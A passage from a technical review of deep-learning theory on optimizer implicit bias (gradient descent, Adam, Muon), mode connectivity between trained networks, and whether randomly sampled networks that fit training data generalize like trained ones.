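where *u* is the direction of the weights. Every turn in direction therefore raises the smoothed margin. Since the margin cannot rise forever, the weights must pass through stretches where they grow with hardly any turning. At such points the weights are almost parallel to the negative gradient, as they are for the maximum-margin solution of a linear model. The same result holds for cross-entropy.

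Under this argument, the direction could still keep drifting, ever more slowly, without reaching a limit. Lyu and Li construct a smooth function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this cannot happen in networks built from standard layers, because the path traced by the direction has finite length. Their proof also requires the scaling property, which excludes bias terms and skip connections. In their experiments, the margins also converged in a DenseNet, which has both.

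The theorems have a weaker conclusion than the linear result. They show only that the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. In a linear model, only the maximum-margin direction satisfies these conditions, but in a deeper network other directions can too.

The diagonal linear network from earlier sections shows that a solution can satisfy the KKT conditions without having the shortest parameter vector. Suppose the network is trained on the single example (2, 1) with label +1, and β₁ and β₂ are again the products of each input's two parameters. The shortest parameter vector with a margin of 1 has products (½, 0). A vector about 1.4 times as long, with products (0, 1), also satisfies the KKT conditions. For the input (−1, 1.5), the first solution outputs −0.5 and the second outputs +1.5.

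If both parameters of the first input start at exactly zero, their gradients are zero and training ends at (0, 1). If they start at 0.001 and the other two parameters start at 1, the first pair grows faster and training eventually approaches (½, 0). But the output for (−1, 1.5) changes sign only when the training margin reaches about 6 million, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the margin, so in practice the starting point determines which of the two solutions training reaches.

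Depth also slows the growth of the weights. In a *k*-layer network, their norm grows like the *k*-th root of log *t*, so with ten layers it rises by only about 7% between a thousand steps and a million. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 and the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops very far from the limit that the theorems describe.

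### Adam, Muon and their norms

To a first approximation, gradient descent, sign descent and Muon each take the step that lowers the loss most for a given length, but they measure length in different norms. Gradient descent uses the ordinary Euclidean length, sign descent uses the max-norm, and Muon uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.

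Muon needs a matrix to differ from gradient descent, because the spectral norm of a single row of weights is its ordinary length. Suppose that the input and the weights are both 2 × 2 matrices, and the output is the sum of the products of their matching entries. There is one training example, with label +1, whose input has 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The three methods, starting from zero, move in the following directions:

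| Method | Direction of the weights | Margin, ordinary length | Margin, max-norm | Margin, spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ | 4.47 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Sign descent | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4.24 | 6 | 6 |

Each method's classifier has the largest margin in that method's own norm. For a new input with 1 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere, Muon's classifier returns a positive output and the others return negative outputs.

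For linear models, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the maximum margin in the max-norm if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to deeper networks. Adam's limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the max-norm margin, and Muon's satisfies them for the margin under a norm equal to the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices.

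These proofs assume a decaying learning rate, exact orthogonalization in Muon and no stability constant δ in Adam. They also assume that the direction converges, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient flow. The networks must be smooth in their parameters, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. Gronich and Vardi give an extra condition under which the results would hold for ReLU, but it appears to fail in their experiments.

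The networks in those experiments had one hidden layer and were trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest margin in the Euclidean norm, Adam and sign descent with momentum in the max-norm, and Muon in the spectral norm. This held for squared ReLU units, which the theory covers, and for ordinary ReLU units. The results support the theory's account of which margin grows, but do not show which margin is best for test accuracy.

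Many people train the matrices with Muon and the remaining parameters with Adam. The norm in the margin problem is then the larger of two terms, one for each group of parameters, and the ratio of the two learning rates multiplies the term for the matrices. Raising Adam's learning rate relative to Muon's therefore changes the margin problem that training solves, even though the loss is the same and both rates decay to zero.

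### How Adam's small constant changes the limit

The constant δ in the denominator of Adam's update is usually only 10⁻⁸, but under cross-entropy the gradient shrinks towards zero and eventually becomes smaller than δ. Adam then behaves like gradient descent, as the previous section explained. Fan and Szepesvári cite earlier proofs that Adam's final direction is that of the ordinary maximum-margin solution if δ is positive and of the max-norm maximum-margin solution if δ is zero.

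We can estimate how long the change takes by ignoring Adam's running averages in the one-example problem, so that each entry of the step is the learning rate times *g*/(|*g*| + δ). With a constant learning rate of 0.001, the gradient stays above δ for about 6,000 steps, while the weights move along (1, 1). The steps then point along (2, 1), but they are tiny and the weight vector is already long, so the predicted class of the input (−1, 1.5) changes only after about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps.

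Fan and Szepesvári prove that such a gap is general for full-batch Adam on separable data when δ is small and the learning rate decays. If the rate falls like 1/√*t*, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like the square of log(1/δ), but the classifier comes close to the ordinary maximum margin only after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/δ. If the rate falls like 1/*t*, the number of steps needed to come close to the maximum margin grows exponentially in a power of 1/δ.

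They checked this on eight synthetic datasets of 64 points in 128 dimensions. At the smallest δ, 10⁻¹¹, the updates were already almost parallel to the gradient when 83% of the distance between the two kinds of margin remained. So the limit theorem for a positive δ is correct but nearly irrelevant to the classifier a finite run returns. Gronich and Vardi leave δ out of their analysis for this reason.

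Batch size can also change the direction Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction when each step uses one example, whereas full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm direction. Sign descent with momentum converges to the max-norm direction at every batch size. A description of Adam's bias should therefore specify the batch size, the dataset and the length of training.

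### Volume without a minimum

The geometry-first account ranks solutions by their loss and their learning coefficient λ, the exponent in the volume of near-solutions. λ is defined only if that volume is finite. In the one-example problem, the weights with loss below ε fill half of the plane for any ε, so the volume is infinite and λ is undefined. The remedy is to restrict the parameters to a bounded space or add a prior that gives little weight to distant parameter values.

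The choice of boundary affects both the point of lowest loss and the exponent λ. If the weights must lie in a disc of radius 10, the point of lowest loss is on the edge at (8.9, 4.5), in the direction of gradient descent. If they must lie in a square with entries between −10 and 10, it is the corner (10, 10), in the direction of sign descent. The exponent λ is 3/2 in the disc and 2 in the square, because it depends on the shape of the edge. These exponents apply only at losses around 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. As the loss threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the disc keeps 83% of its low-loss area, which corresponds to an effective λ of about 0.08.

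At realistic losses, nearly all the settings that classify the example correctly count equally in the posterior. If the prior is uniform on the disc or the square and that region is large, a classifier drawn from the posterior has about a 46% chance of putting the input (−1, 1.5) in the positive class. Gradient descent from zero never puts it there and sign descent always does, so volume explains neither result.

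However, explaining this result by the training dynamics has a weakness, because gradient descent on a linear model converges to the same direction whatever the path, starting point or learning rate. That direction solves an optimization problem defined by the data, and the optimizer determines only the norm. Along a unit vector *u*, the loss at distance *s* from the origin falls like exp(−*s* × margin), so at a given large distance the loss is lowest in the maximum-margin direction. Once the norm is chosen, that direction is a property of the loss landscape.

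Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues, which shows that adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights and shrinking it towards zero gives the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. A Gaussian prior adds this penalty, so gradient descent's limiting direction is that of the most probable weights under a very wide Gaussian prior. The posterior, however, is spread over all the directions that separate the data, while gradient descent picks only one.

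More data would narrow that spread. The two examples with inputs (1, 4) and (1, −1) leave a range of separating directions 59 degrees wide, compared with 180 degrees for the single example. With enough data for a fixed model, there may be no direction that separates the classes, and the loss then has a finite minimum again. Singular learning theory studies this case, where the number of data points grows and the model stays the same. The difficulty arises for models large enough to classify every training example correctly, as many image classifiers do. Language models trained on web text don't come close to a loss of zero, so the maximum-margin theorems have little direct bearing on them.

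Weight decay restores a finite solution even for separable data. In the one-example problem, adding 0.05‖*w*‖² to the loss gives a minimum at about (1.13, 0.56). The loss curves upwards in every direction there and λ is 1, so the usual theory applies. The decay in AdamW, by contrast, isn't part of the loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results on where such methods can converge. With decay coefficient ω, every limit point of AdamW has entries no larger than 1/ω, and every limit point of Muon has a spectral norm of at most 1/ω.

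In sign descent, each step moves a weight by η and the decay pulls it back by ηω|*w*|, so the two balance when |*w*| = 1/ω. With ω = 0.1, sign descent on the one example converges to (10, 10) and Muon to (8.9, 4.5). These are the lowest-loss points of the square and the disc above, and they still put the input (−1, 1.5) in opposite classes. The bounded space that the geometry-first account requires is therefore no longer arbitrary, but the optimizer determines its shape and the decay coefficient determines its size.

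## Do differently trained solutions lie in one connected low-loss set?

Weight decay keeps the weights from growing forever under AdamW and Muon, but in the one-example problem the limits it set for the two methods led them to different points with different predictions. Such points could be the bottoms of separate basins, or they could lie on one low-loss surface, joined by a path along which the loss hardly rises.

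Mode connectivity is the existence of a low-loss path between two trained solutions, or "modes". *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) defines an exact version, in which the set of all minimizers is connected. Training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so researchers instead look for a path between two trained networks and measure how far the loss rises along it.

### Curves, straight lines and barriers

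That rise is the barrier. For a straight line between solutions $w_A$ and $w_B$, *BUMP* (2026) uses a definition from Frankle and colleagues:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1} L\big((1-t)w_A + t\,w_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(w_A)+L(w_B)\big).$$

Two networks are linearly connected if this barrier is close to zero. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns that the formula can mislead when one endpoint is much worse than the other. For example, if the loss rises steadily from 0 at one endpoint to 1 at the other, the formula gives a barrier of ½, even though the loss never exceeds that of the worse endpoint.

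In the two-parameter network *abx*, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², a zero-loss curve can connect two solutions even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on the curve *ab* = 1, but at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), *ab* is about 3 and the loss is 2.05.

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also compute the same function, but any path between them, straight or curved, must cross a barrier, because *a* has to change sign along the way. Where *a* is zero, the output is zero and the loss is ½.

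A second hidden unit removes it. The output is now (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)*x*. Suppose the first unit starts at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). If both weights of the first unit shrink as √(1 − *t*) while those of the second grow as √*t*, the products add up to 1 throughout. Once the first unit reaches zero, it can grow back to (−1, −1) while the second shrinks to zero again. Most explanations of mode connectivity rely on spare units in a similar way.

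### Low-loss curves between separate runs

Researchers long believed that the loss landscapes of deep networks were full of poor, isolated minima, according to *Model Merging* (2026). In 2018 Garipov and colleagues, and independently Draxler and colleagues, found low-loss curves between networks trained from different random starts. Garipov's group joined two solutions by two straight segments that meet at a bend, and trained the bend to lower the average loss along the path. Draxler's group stretched a chain of points between the solutions like an elastic band, and lowered the loss by moving each point at right angles to the band.

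Would this work if the two runs had used different training methods? Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, trained a VGG16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 by SGD with batches of 100, and then trained six variants. Each changed one thing:

- batches of 4,000 images;
- Adam instead of SGD, with its own learning rate;
- a linear learning-rate decay instead of a stepwise one;
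- a hundredth of the weight decay;
- a wider spread of starting weights;
- no random cropping of the images.

In all six cases, training the bend for a few epochs produced a curve on which every network had nearly the same validation accuracy as the endpoints. Adam's solution was therefore in the same connected basin as SGD's, at least as measured by validation accuracy.

*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) notes that such experiments connect typical solutions found by gradient training, not all solutions. It proves that a low-loss path joins two networks if one can switch off a suitable set of units in each without raising the training loss much. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) reviews other theorems, including Nguyen's result that, for networks whose layers narrow towards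 the output, every low-loss set is connected if the first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples.

### Straight lines after reordering the hidden units

The straight line between the solutions of two independent training runs usually crosses a high loss barrier. One trivial cause is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so a layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent orderings. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can copy its inputs by sending each through its own hidden unit. Swapping the two hidden units gives another solution. Halfway between these solutions, both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. The loss there is ½, compared with 0 at either solution, when measured as half the summed squared error on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

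Any curve between the two solutions in this example must also pass through higher loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that the minimizers of a linear network with *l* square, invertible layers form 2^(*l*−1) separate pieces, and the two solutions lie in different pieces. They also prove that if each layer has at least two units, reordering the hidden units is enough to connect any two minimizers.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that all the solutions SGD finds are linearly connected once their units are put in matching order. Finding that order is a hard search problem. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth and colleagues, gives algorithms for it and tests them on VGG-16 and ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. At the standard width, a loss barrier remained between the matched solutions, but it shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for wide ResNets.

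The training method affects these barriers. In a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) found that switching from SGD to Adam made the solutions significantly less connected. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) removed the effects of reordering and rescaling, and compared solutions from ordinary SGD, a method that seeks flat regions, and a procedure that produces sharp minima. Flatter endpoints tended to have lower barriers between them.

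Networks separated by a barrier have sometimes learned different things. Zhao and colleagues cite two examples. Juneja and colleagues found that language models without a linear connection generalized by different strategies, and Lubana and colleagues found that networks without a linear connection rely on different attributes of the input. A barrier only suggests such a difference, because the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have a barrier between them but compute the same function.

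### The solutions AdamW and Muon can settle on

The experiments above test whether any path of low-loss networks connects two solutions. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues look for a low-loss path where every point is also one the optimizer could settle at. They use the weight-decay limits from the previous section. With decay coefficient ω, the limit is 1/ω on the absolute value of each weight for AdamW and 1/ω on the spectral norm for Muon.

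They then study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and take all the exact fits to the training data that satisfy an optimizer's limit in both layers. This set contains every exact fit the optimizer can converge to, but training from an ordinary start may reach only a small part of it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that training with Muon can end at any point in Muon's set, but in their proof the run also starts at that point.

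Their main theorem states that each optimizer's set is connected if the network is wide enough. The proof for Muon goes as follows:

1. Each hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. If two units have the same on-off pattern and the same output sign, merge them gradually into one. The output on the training data stays the same, and the norms do not grow.
2. If *P* patterns are possible, at most 2*P* units remain active. With a width of at least 4*P*, the active units of one solution fit into one half of the layer and those of the other into the other half.
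3. Shrink the weights of one half as √(1 − *t*) and grow those of the other as √*t*. The outputs are a mixture of two exact fits, so the loss stays at zero, and the norms stay within the limit.

The width the theorem requires can be very large. Ten training examples in general position with two input variables allow 20 patterns, so the theorem requires 80 hidden units. A hundred examples with ten input variables allow almost four trillion patterns, which raises the requirement, 4*P*, to about 15 trillion units. This width is sufficient, but the solutions of much narrower networks may also be connected. For AdamW, the threshold depends on the data and the decay coefficient, and the proof shows that it is finite without giving a formula.

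Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that, with one decay coefficient fixed, AdamW's set and Muon's set either always intersect or become disjoint once the other coefficient passes a threshold. In wide networks, a zero-loss path connects the two optimizers' solutions even when the sets are disjoint, but part of that path lies outside both sets.

### A narrow network that separates the two optimizers

In a narrow network, even that path can be missing. Zhang, Kim and colleagues construct an example in which the network has only two hidden units and the training set contains the negative of every input. The smallest version has four inputs, (5/6, 1/6), (−5/6, 11/6) and their negatives, all with target 1.

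A unit without a bias term cannot be on for both an input and its negative, so each unit has to take one member of each pair. There are two ways to divide the inputs (apart from swapping the units), and each determines the function completely:

| Function | Output for the input (0, 1) | Largest ω at which AdamW allows it | Largest ω at which Muon allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x_1 + x_2\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0.595 |
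| $1.2\,\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 0 | 0.913 | 0.645 |

If ω is 0.95 for AdamW and 0.62 for Muon, AdamW can only fit the data with the function in the first row and Muon only with the one in the second. To get from one to the other, a unit has to switch from an input to its negative. During the switch it is off for both, and the other unit can be on for only one of them, so the loss is at least ½. The two functions therefore lie in separate basins, and the optimizer determines which one training can end in. The learning coefficient λ is 2 at every solution, so it does not distinguish the two functions.

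But the separation depends on the decay coefficient lying in a narrow window. Below 0.595, both optimizers allow both functions, and the limits no longer determine the outcome. The separation also disappears with two more hidden units. The wider network can shrink one pair of units while growing the other, and on the way it computes

$$(1-t)\,\lvert x_1 + x_2\rvert + 1.2\,t\,\lvert x_1\rvert,$$

which fits all four examples for every *t*.

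### Paths between GPT-2 models

Zhang, Kim and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on five text datasets, for 15,000 steps each, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for AdamW and Muon. To join two models, they first put the attention heads and hidden units in matching order and rotated the internal coordinates of one model to fit the other's. They then compared a straight line with a path that has one trained bend. The barriers in validation loss between models from the same optimizer were:

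| Dataset | AdamW, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

They built the same kind of path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, using a larger network trained on One Billion Word, and tracked the stable rank of one weight matrix along it. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is near 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the number of singular values if they are all the same size.

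| Position on the path | AdamW | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| Stable rank | 60.6 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 100.3 | 108.1 | 123.3 | 139.9 |

The stable rank hardly changed along the path between two models trained with the same optimizer, but it more than doubled along the path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. There, the loss was at most 0.06 above the linear interpolation between the endpoint losses, which is no worse than the same-optimizer barriers on that dataset.

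The theorem about norm limits probably does not explain the difference between the two spectra. The best decay coefficients for these larger models were 0.1 for AdamW and 0.01 for Muon, so the limits are 10 for any single weight under AdamW and 100 for the spectral norm under Muon. Individual weights in trained language models are usually far smaller than 10. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, and these models were nowhere near one.

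Whether a loss increase of 0.06 is small depends on the purpose. It is small compared with the 0.45 on a straight line, but twice the gap between the tuned AdamW and Muon models. If the training loss rises by as much as the validation loss, the increase adds about 60 million to the free energy over about a billion training tokens. To offset that, λ would have to be almost 3 million lower in the middle of the path. So the two models can lie in one connected set at a loss of 3.55 while being in separate regions of the Bayesian posterior.

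### Runs that differ only in learning rate

None of the curve-finding studies above joined two runs that differed only in the size of the learning rate. Gotmare and colleagues came closest, joining runs with different decay schedules. They also found low-loss curves between runs that differed more, such as when one used Adam, so failing to find one between runs with different learning rates would be surprising.

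Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the barriers along straight lines between networks that shared the first stage of a two-stage schedule but had different final learning rates. When the initial rate was in the best range, the finished networks were close together and linearly connected, whatever the final rate. When the initial rate was higher, a barrier in training error, but mostly not in test error, appeared between the networks finished at the lowest and highest final rates. When a network had converged at a very low rate, a much higher one could catapult it to a different minimum, with a high barrier in between.

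Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, averaged the weights of two networks trained at the same learning rate. For ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100, the average was more accurate than the single networks by a median of 1.2 percentage points at a rate of 0.2, but by only 0.2 points at 0.01, even though the single networks reached about 75% at either rate. When they also varied the batch size, the gain tracked the ratio of learning rate to batch size, rising to a peak and then falling as the ratio increased. When they merged models trained on different tasks, those trained with moderately high noise merged best with each other but were less compatible with models trained at other noise levels. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of mixed learning rates, and it suggests that straight paths between solutions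 do get worse when the learning rates differ.

### Functions and volumes along a path

Networks joined by a low-loss path are not necessarily equivalent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that networks along such paths make different predictions on test points, so they are not all reordered or rescaled copies of one another. In the GPT-2 experiments, networks between the AdamW and Muon endpoints did better on text from other datasets than would be expected from the endpoint losses.

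All solutions of the diagonal linear network from the section on learning rates also form one connected set, so the larger learning rate changed the function without moving training to another basin.

The learning coefficient λ can also vary within a connected set. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is zero on both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. λ is ¼ on the axis where *w*₂ is zero, including the origin, and ½ on the rest of the other axis. Nobody seems to have measured the local learning coefficient along a path between trained networks, although doing so would show directly whether the endpoints rank above the middle under the geometry-first account.

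Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured curvature along paths between Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They found the paths with Draxler's elastic-band method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the endpoints, but the sharpness and the trace of the Hessian rose steeply towards the middle. They then placed networks on a path and ran SGD, projecting every update back onto the path. The networks drifted to the nearer endpoint even where the loss increased on the way, and they drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

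Their explanation is a valley whose floor runs along *y* and whose walls have curvature *g*(*y*). Random noise of strength *T* pushes the weights up the walls, and the average push back includes a component towards lower *g*. If the loss on the valley floor is ℓ(*y*), the long-run probability of each position is

$$p(y) \propto \frac{e^{-\ell(y)/T}}{\sqrt{g(y)}}.$$

Di Carlo and colleagues omit the square root, but a direct calculation gives it. If the curvature doubles in 100 directions, the probability falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so a path can be nearly impossible to cross even when the loss along it is flat.

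The factor 1/√*g* is the width of the band of near-solutions, which also varied along the curve *ab* = 1. In this model, then, the volume of near-solutions confines training to its endpoint. The noise strength *T*, which is roughly proportional to learning rate divided by batch size, plays the role of 1/*n* in the Bayesian posterior. The larger *T* is, the more extra loss a wider band can offset. If the loss is constant along the floor, *T* affects only how fast the weights drift.

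The model assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge is not true of SGD. The rise in curvature may also be partly due to how they built the paths. The elastic-band search ended at a learning rate of 0.001, and a noisier search might have found flatter paths.

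## Does a randomly drawn network that fits the data generalize like a trained one?

In the valley model of Di Carlo and colleagues, the weights stay where the band of near-solutions is widest. If volume has that much influence, a network may not need an optimizer to generalize well. One could test this by drawing weights at random, discarding every network that gets a training example wrong, and measuring how well the rest do on new data. Under the volume hypothesis, they should do well, because networks that generalize well fill most of the volume of those that fit the training data.

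Randomly drawing networks that fit the data is the most direct way to test the effect of loss geometry without training dynamics, because it involves no gradient, learning rate or path. The draws come from a Bayesian posterior that is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, so the free energy of a region of these networks is minus the logarithm of its volume under the prior. If the random networks generalize well, that would explain why trained networks do too, but only if training ends at the same kind of network as a random draw.

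### Comparing functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that training produces with those of randomly drawn networks that fit the data. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even from odd MNIST digits. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped after the first epoch with no training errors. They recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and counted each pattern of answers as one function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns.

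Researchers estimated how often SGD reaches each function from a million training runs. They then drew a million functions that fit the training data from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of randomly weighted networks in the limit of infinite width. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and a function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws.

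The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of every function follows from 100 numbers, the chances of misclassifying each image. Most of these must be close to zero when the average error is below 2%. Two methods that misclassify the same few ambiguous digits about equally often will therefore give similar probabilities for all the functions.

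Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adadelta gave similar results, and AdaGrad's were still similar after 64 more epochs. Mingard and colleagues conclude that volume explains why large networks generalize at all, while the optimizer and its settings make smaller differences. Those differences can still matter in practice. With Adam and a cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512.

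They attribute the agreement to the enormous differences in volume between functions. If one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, more starting points probably lead to it too. When they randomized 20% of the training labels, which makes the volumes less unequal, the agreement broke down. SGD's error rose to 13.4%, against 5.80% for the random draws, and the functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs.

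### Guess and check

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the result does not apply to practical networks because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide ones. Chiang and colleagues had avoided this approximation in 2023 by drawing finite networks. In a procedure they called guess and check, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks with no training errors. They compared these with SGD-trained networks at similar training loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms to cancel the effect of weight scale on the cross-entropy. The test errors were similar, and they concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture.

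Guess and check is only feasible for tiny datasets. A random guess at *n* binary labels is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four billion for 32 examples. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with at most 32 training images from two classes. In their main example, they collected 2,000 networks per method that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The architecture was LeNet, a small convolutional network:

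| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard scale | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so they produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, and training stalls with small margins. The standard (Kaiming) initialization avoids this problem by scaling the weights to the size of each layer. This scaling makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

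Guess and check also treats all networks without training errors alike, whereas a posterior based on cross-entropy favors wider margins. With 16 examples, that preference is at most a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, between any two networks that fit. Some of the gap between 82.8% and 96.3% may therefore come from how a fit is defined rather than from the optimizer.

Whether wider random networks generalize better depends on how the loss is normalized. Chiang and colleagues normalized by the product of the weight norms and reported that, at a fixed normalized loss, random networks generalize better as they get wider. But that product overstates how steeply the output can change with the input, and the overstatement grows with the rank of the weight matrices, so losses normalized this way are not comparable across widths. Peleg and Hein normalized by the steepest slope they measured at any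 training or test image instead, and the trend reversed.

Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization. SGD's accuracy rose with width, but the random networks' accuracy hardly changed. The chance that a random network fits the training data did not change with width either. Adding layers made the random networks worse and left SGD the same or worse. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small datasets.

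### Estimating volumes

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes too small to find by random sampling, and they call the logarithm of the volume entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated the entropy for a small network trained to classify points on a spiral. Among networks without training errors, those in the region of largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

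*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to several machine-learning tasks. At low training loss, the largest volume generally belonged to networks that did at least as well on test data as SGD-trained ones. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

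If random networks do better than trained ones, volume favors good solutions but training does not end at typical ones. Related work on modular arithmetic supports this reading. Networks on such tasks often "grok", which means they fit the training data long before they generalize. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it gets stuck as a glass, and reports an especially large advantage for high-volume networks. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had mastered modular arithmetic then memorized new, noisy data. Those sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

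### More data changes which networks are typical

Peleg and Hein's results might differ from those of Yang and colleagues because Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. Suppose that, before any training data, networks that misclassify 30% of inputs fill 10²⁰ times as much volume as networks that misclassify 2%. Each training example rules out, on average, 30% of the remaining volume of the poor networks and 2% of that of the good ones. After 30 examples, the poor networks still fill about 10¹⁶ times as much volume. The two volumes are equal after 137 examples, and after 300 the good networks fill about 10²⁴ times as much.

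Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this explanation with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format. Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so volume is simply a count of weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. Let *g*(*A*, *Q*) be the number of settings that classify *A* training images and *Q* test images correctly. Pakman and colleagues estimated this count with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk over weight settings:

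1. Set the estimate of *g* to 1 for every pair (*A*, *Q*), and set a factor *f* to *e* ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here between three and nine, and compute the new pair (*A*′, *Q*′).
3. Accept the flips with probability min(1, *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′)), and otherwise undo them.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by *f*, and add one to its count of visits.
5. Once the visits are nearly equal across pairs (the rarest has, say, 80% of the average), reset the counts and replace *f* by its square root.
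6. Repeat from step 2 until log *f* is at most 2⁻¹⁷.

The acceptance rule favors moves to pairs that are estimated to be rarer. If the estimates are *e*⁵⁰ for one pair and *e*⁴⁰ for another, the walk accepts every move from the common pair to the rare one, but only about one in 22,000 moves back. With correct estimates, it would visit all pairs equally often. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

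Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally swapped networks. To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point window around the peak, but the slowest run still took 645 hours.

Among networks without training errors, the count peaks at one test accuracy and drops steeply on either side, so a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of the same networks trained by Adam, using a method for binary weights called BinaryConnect. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units. With full-batch training, the trained networks were ahead by the following numbers of percentage points:

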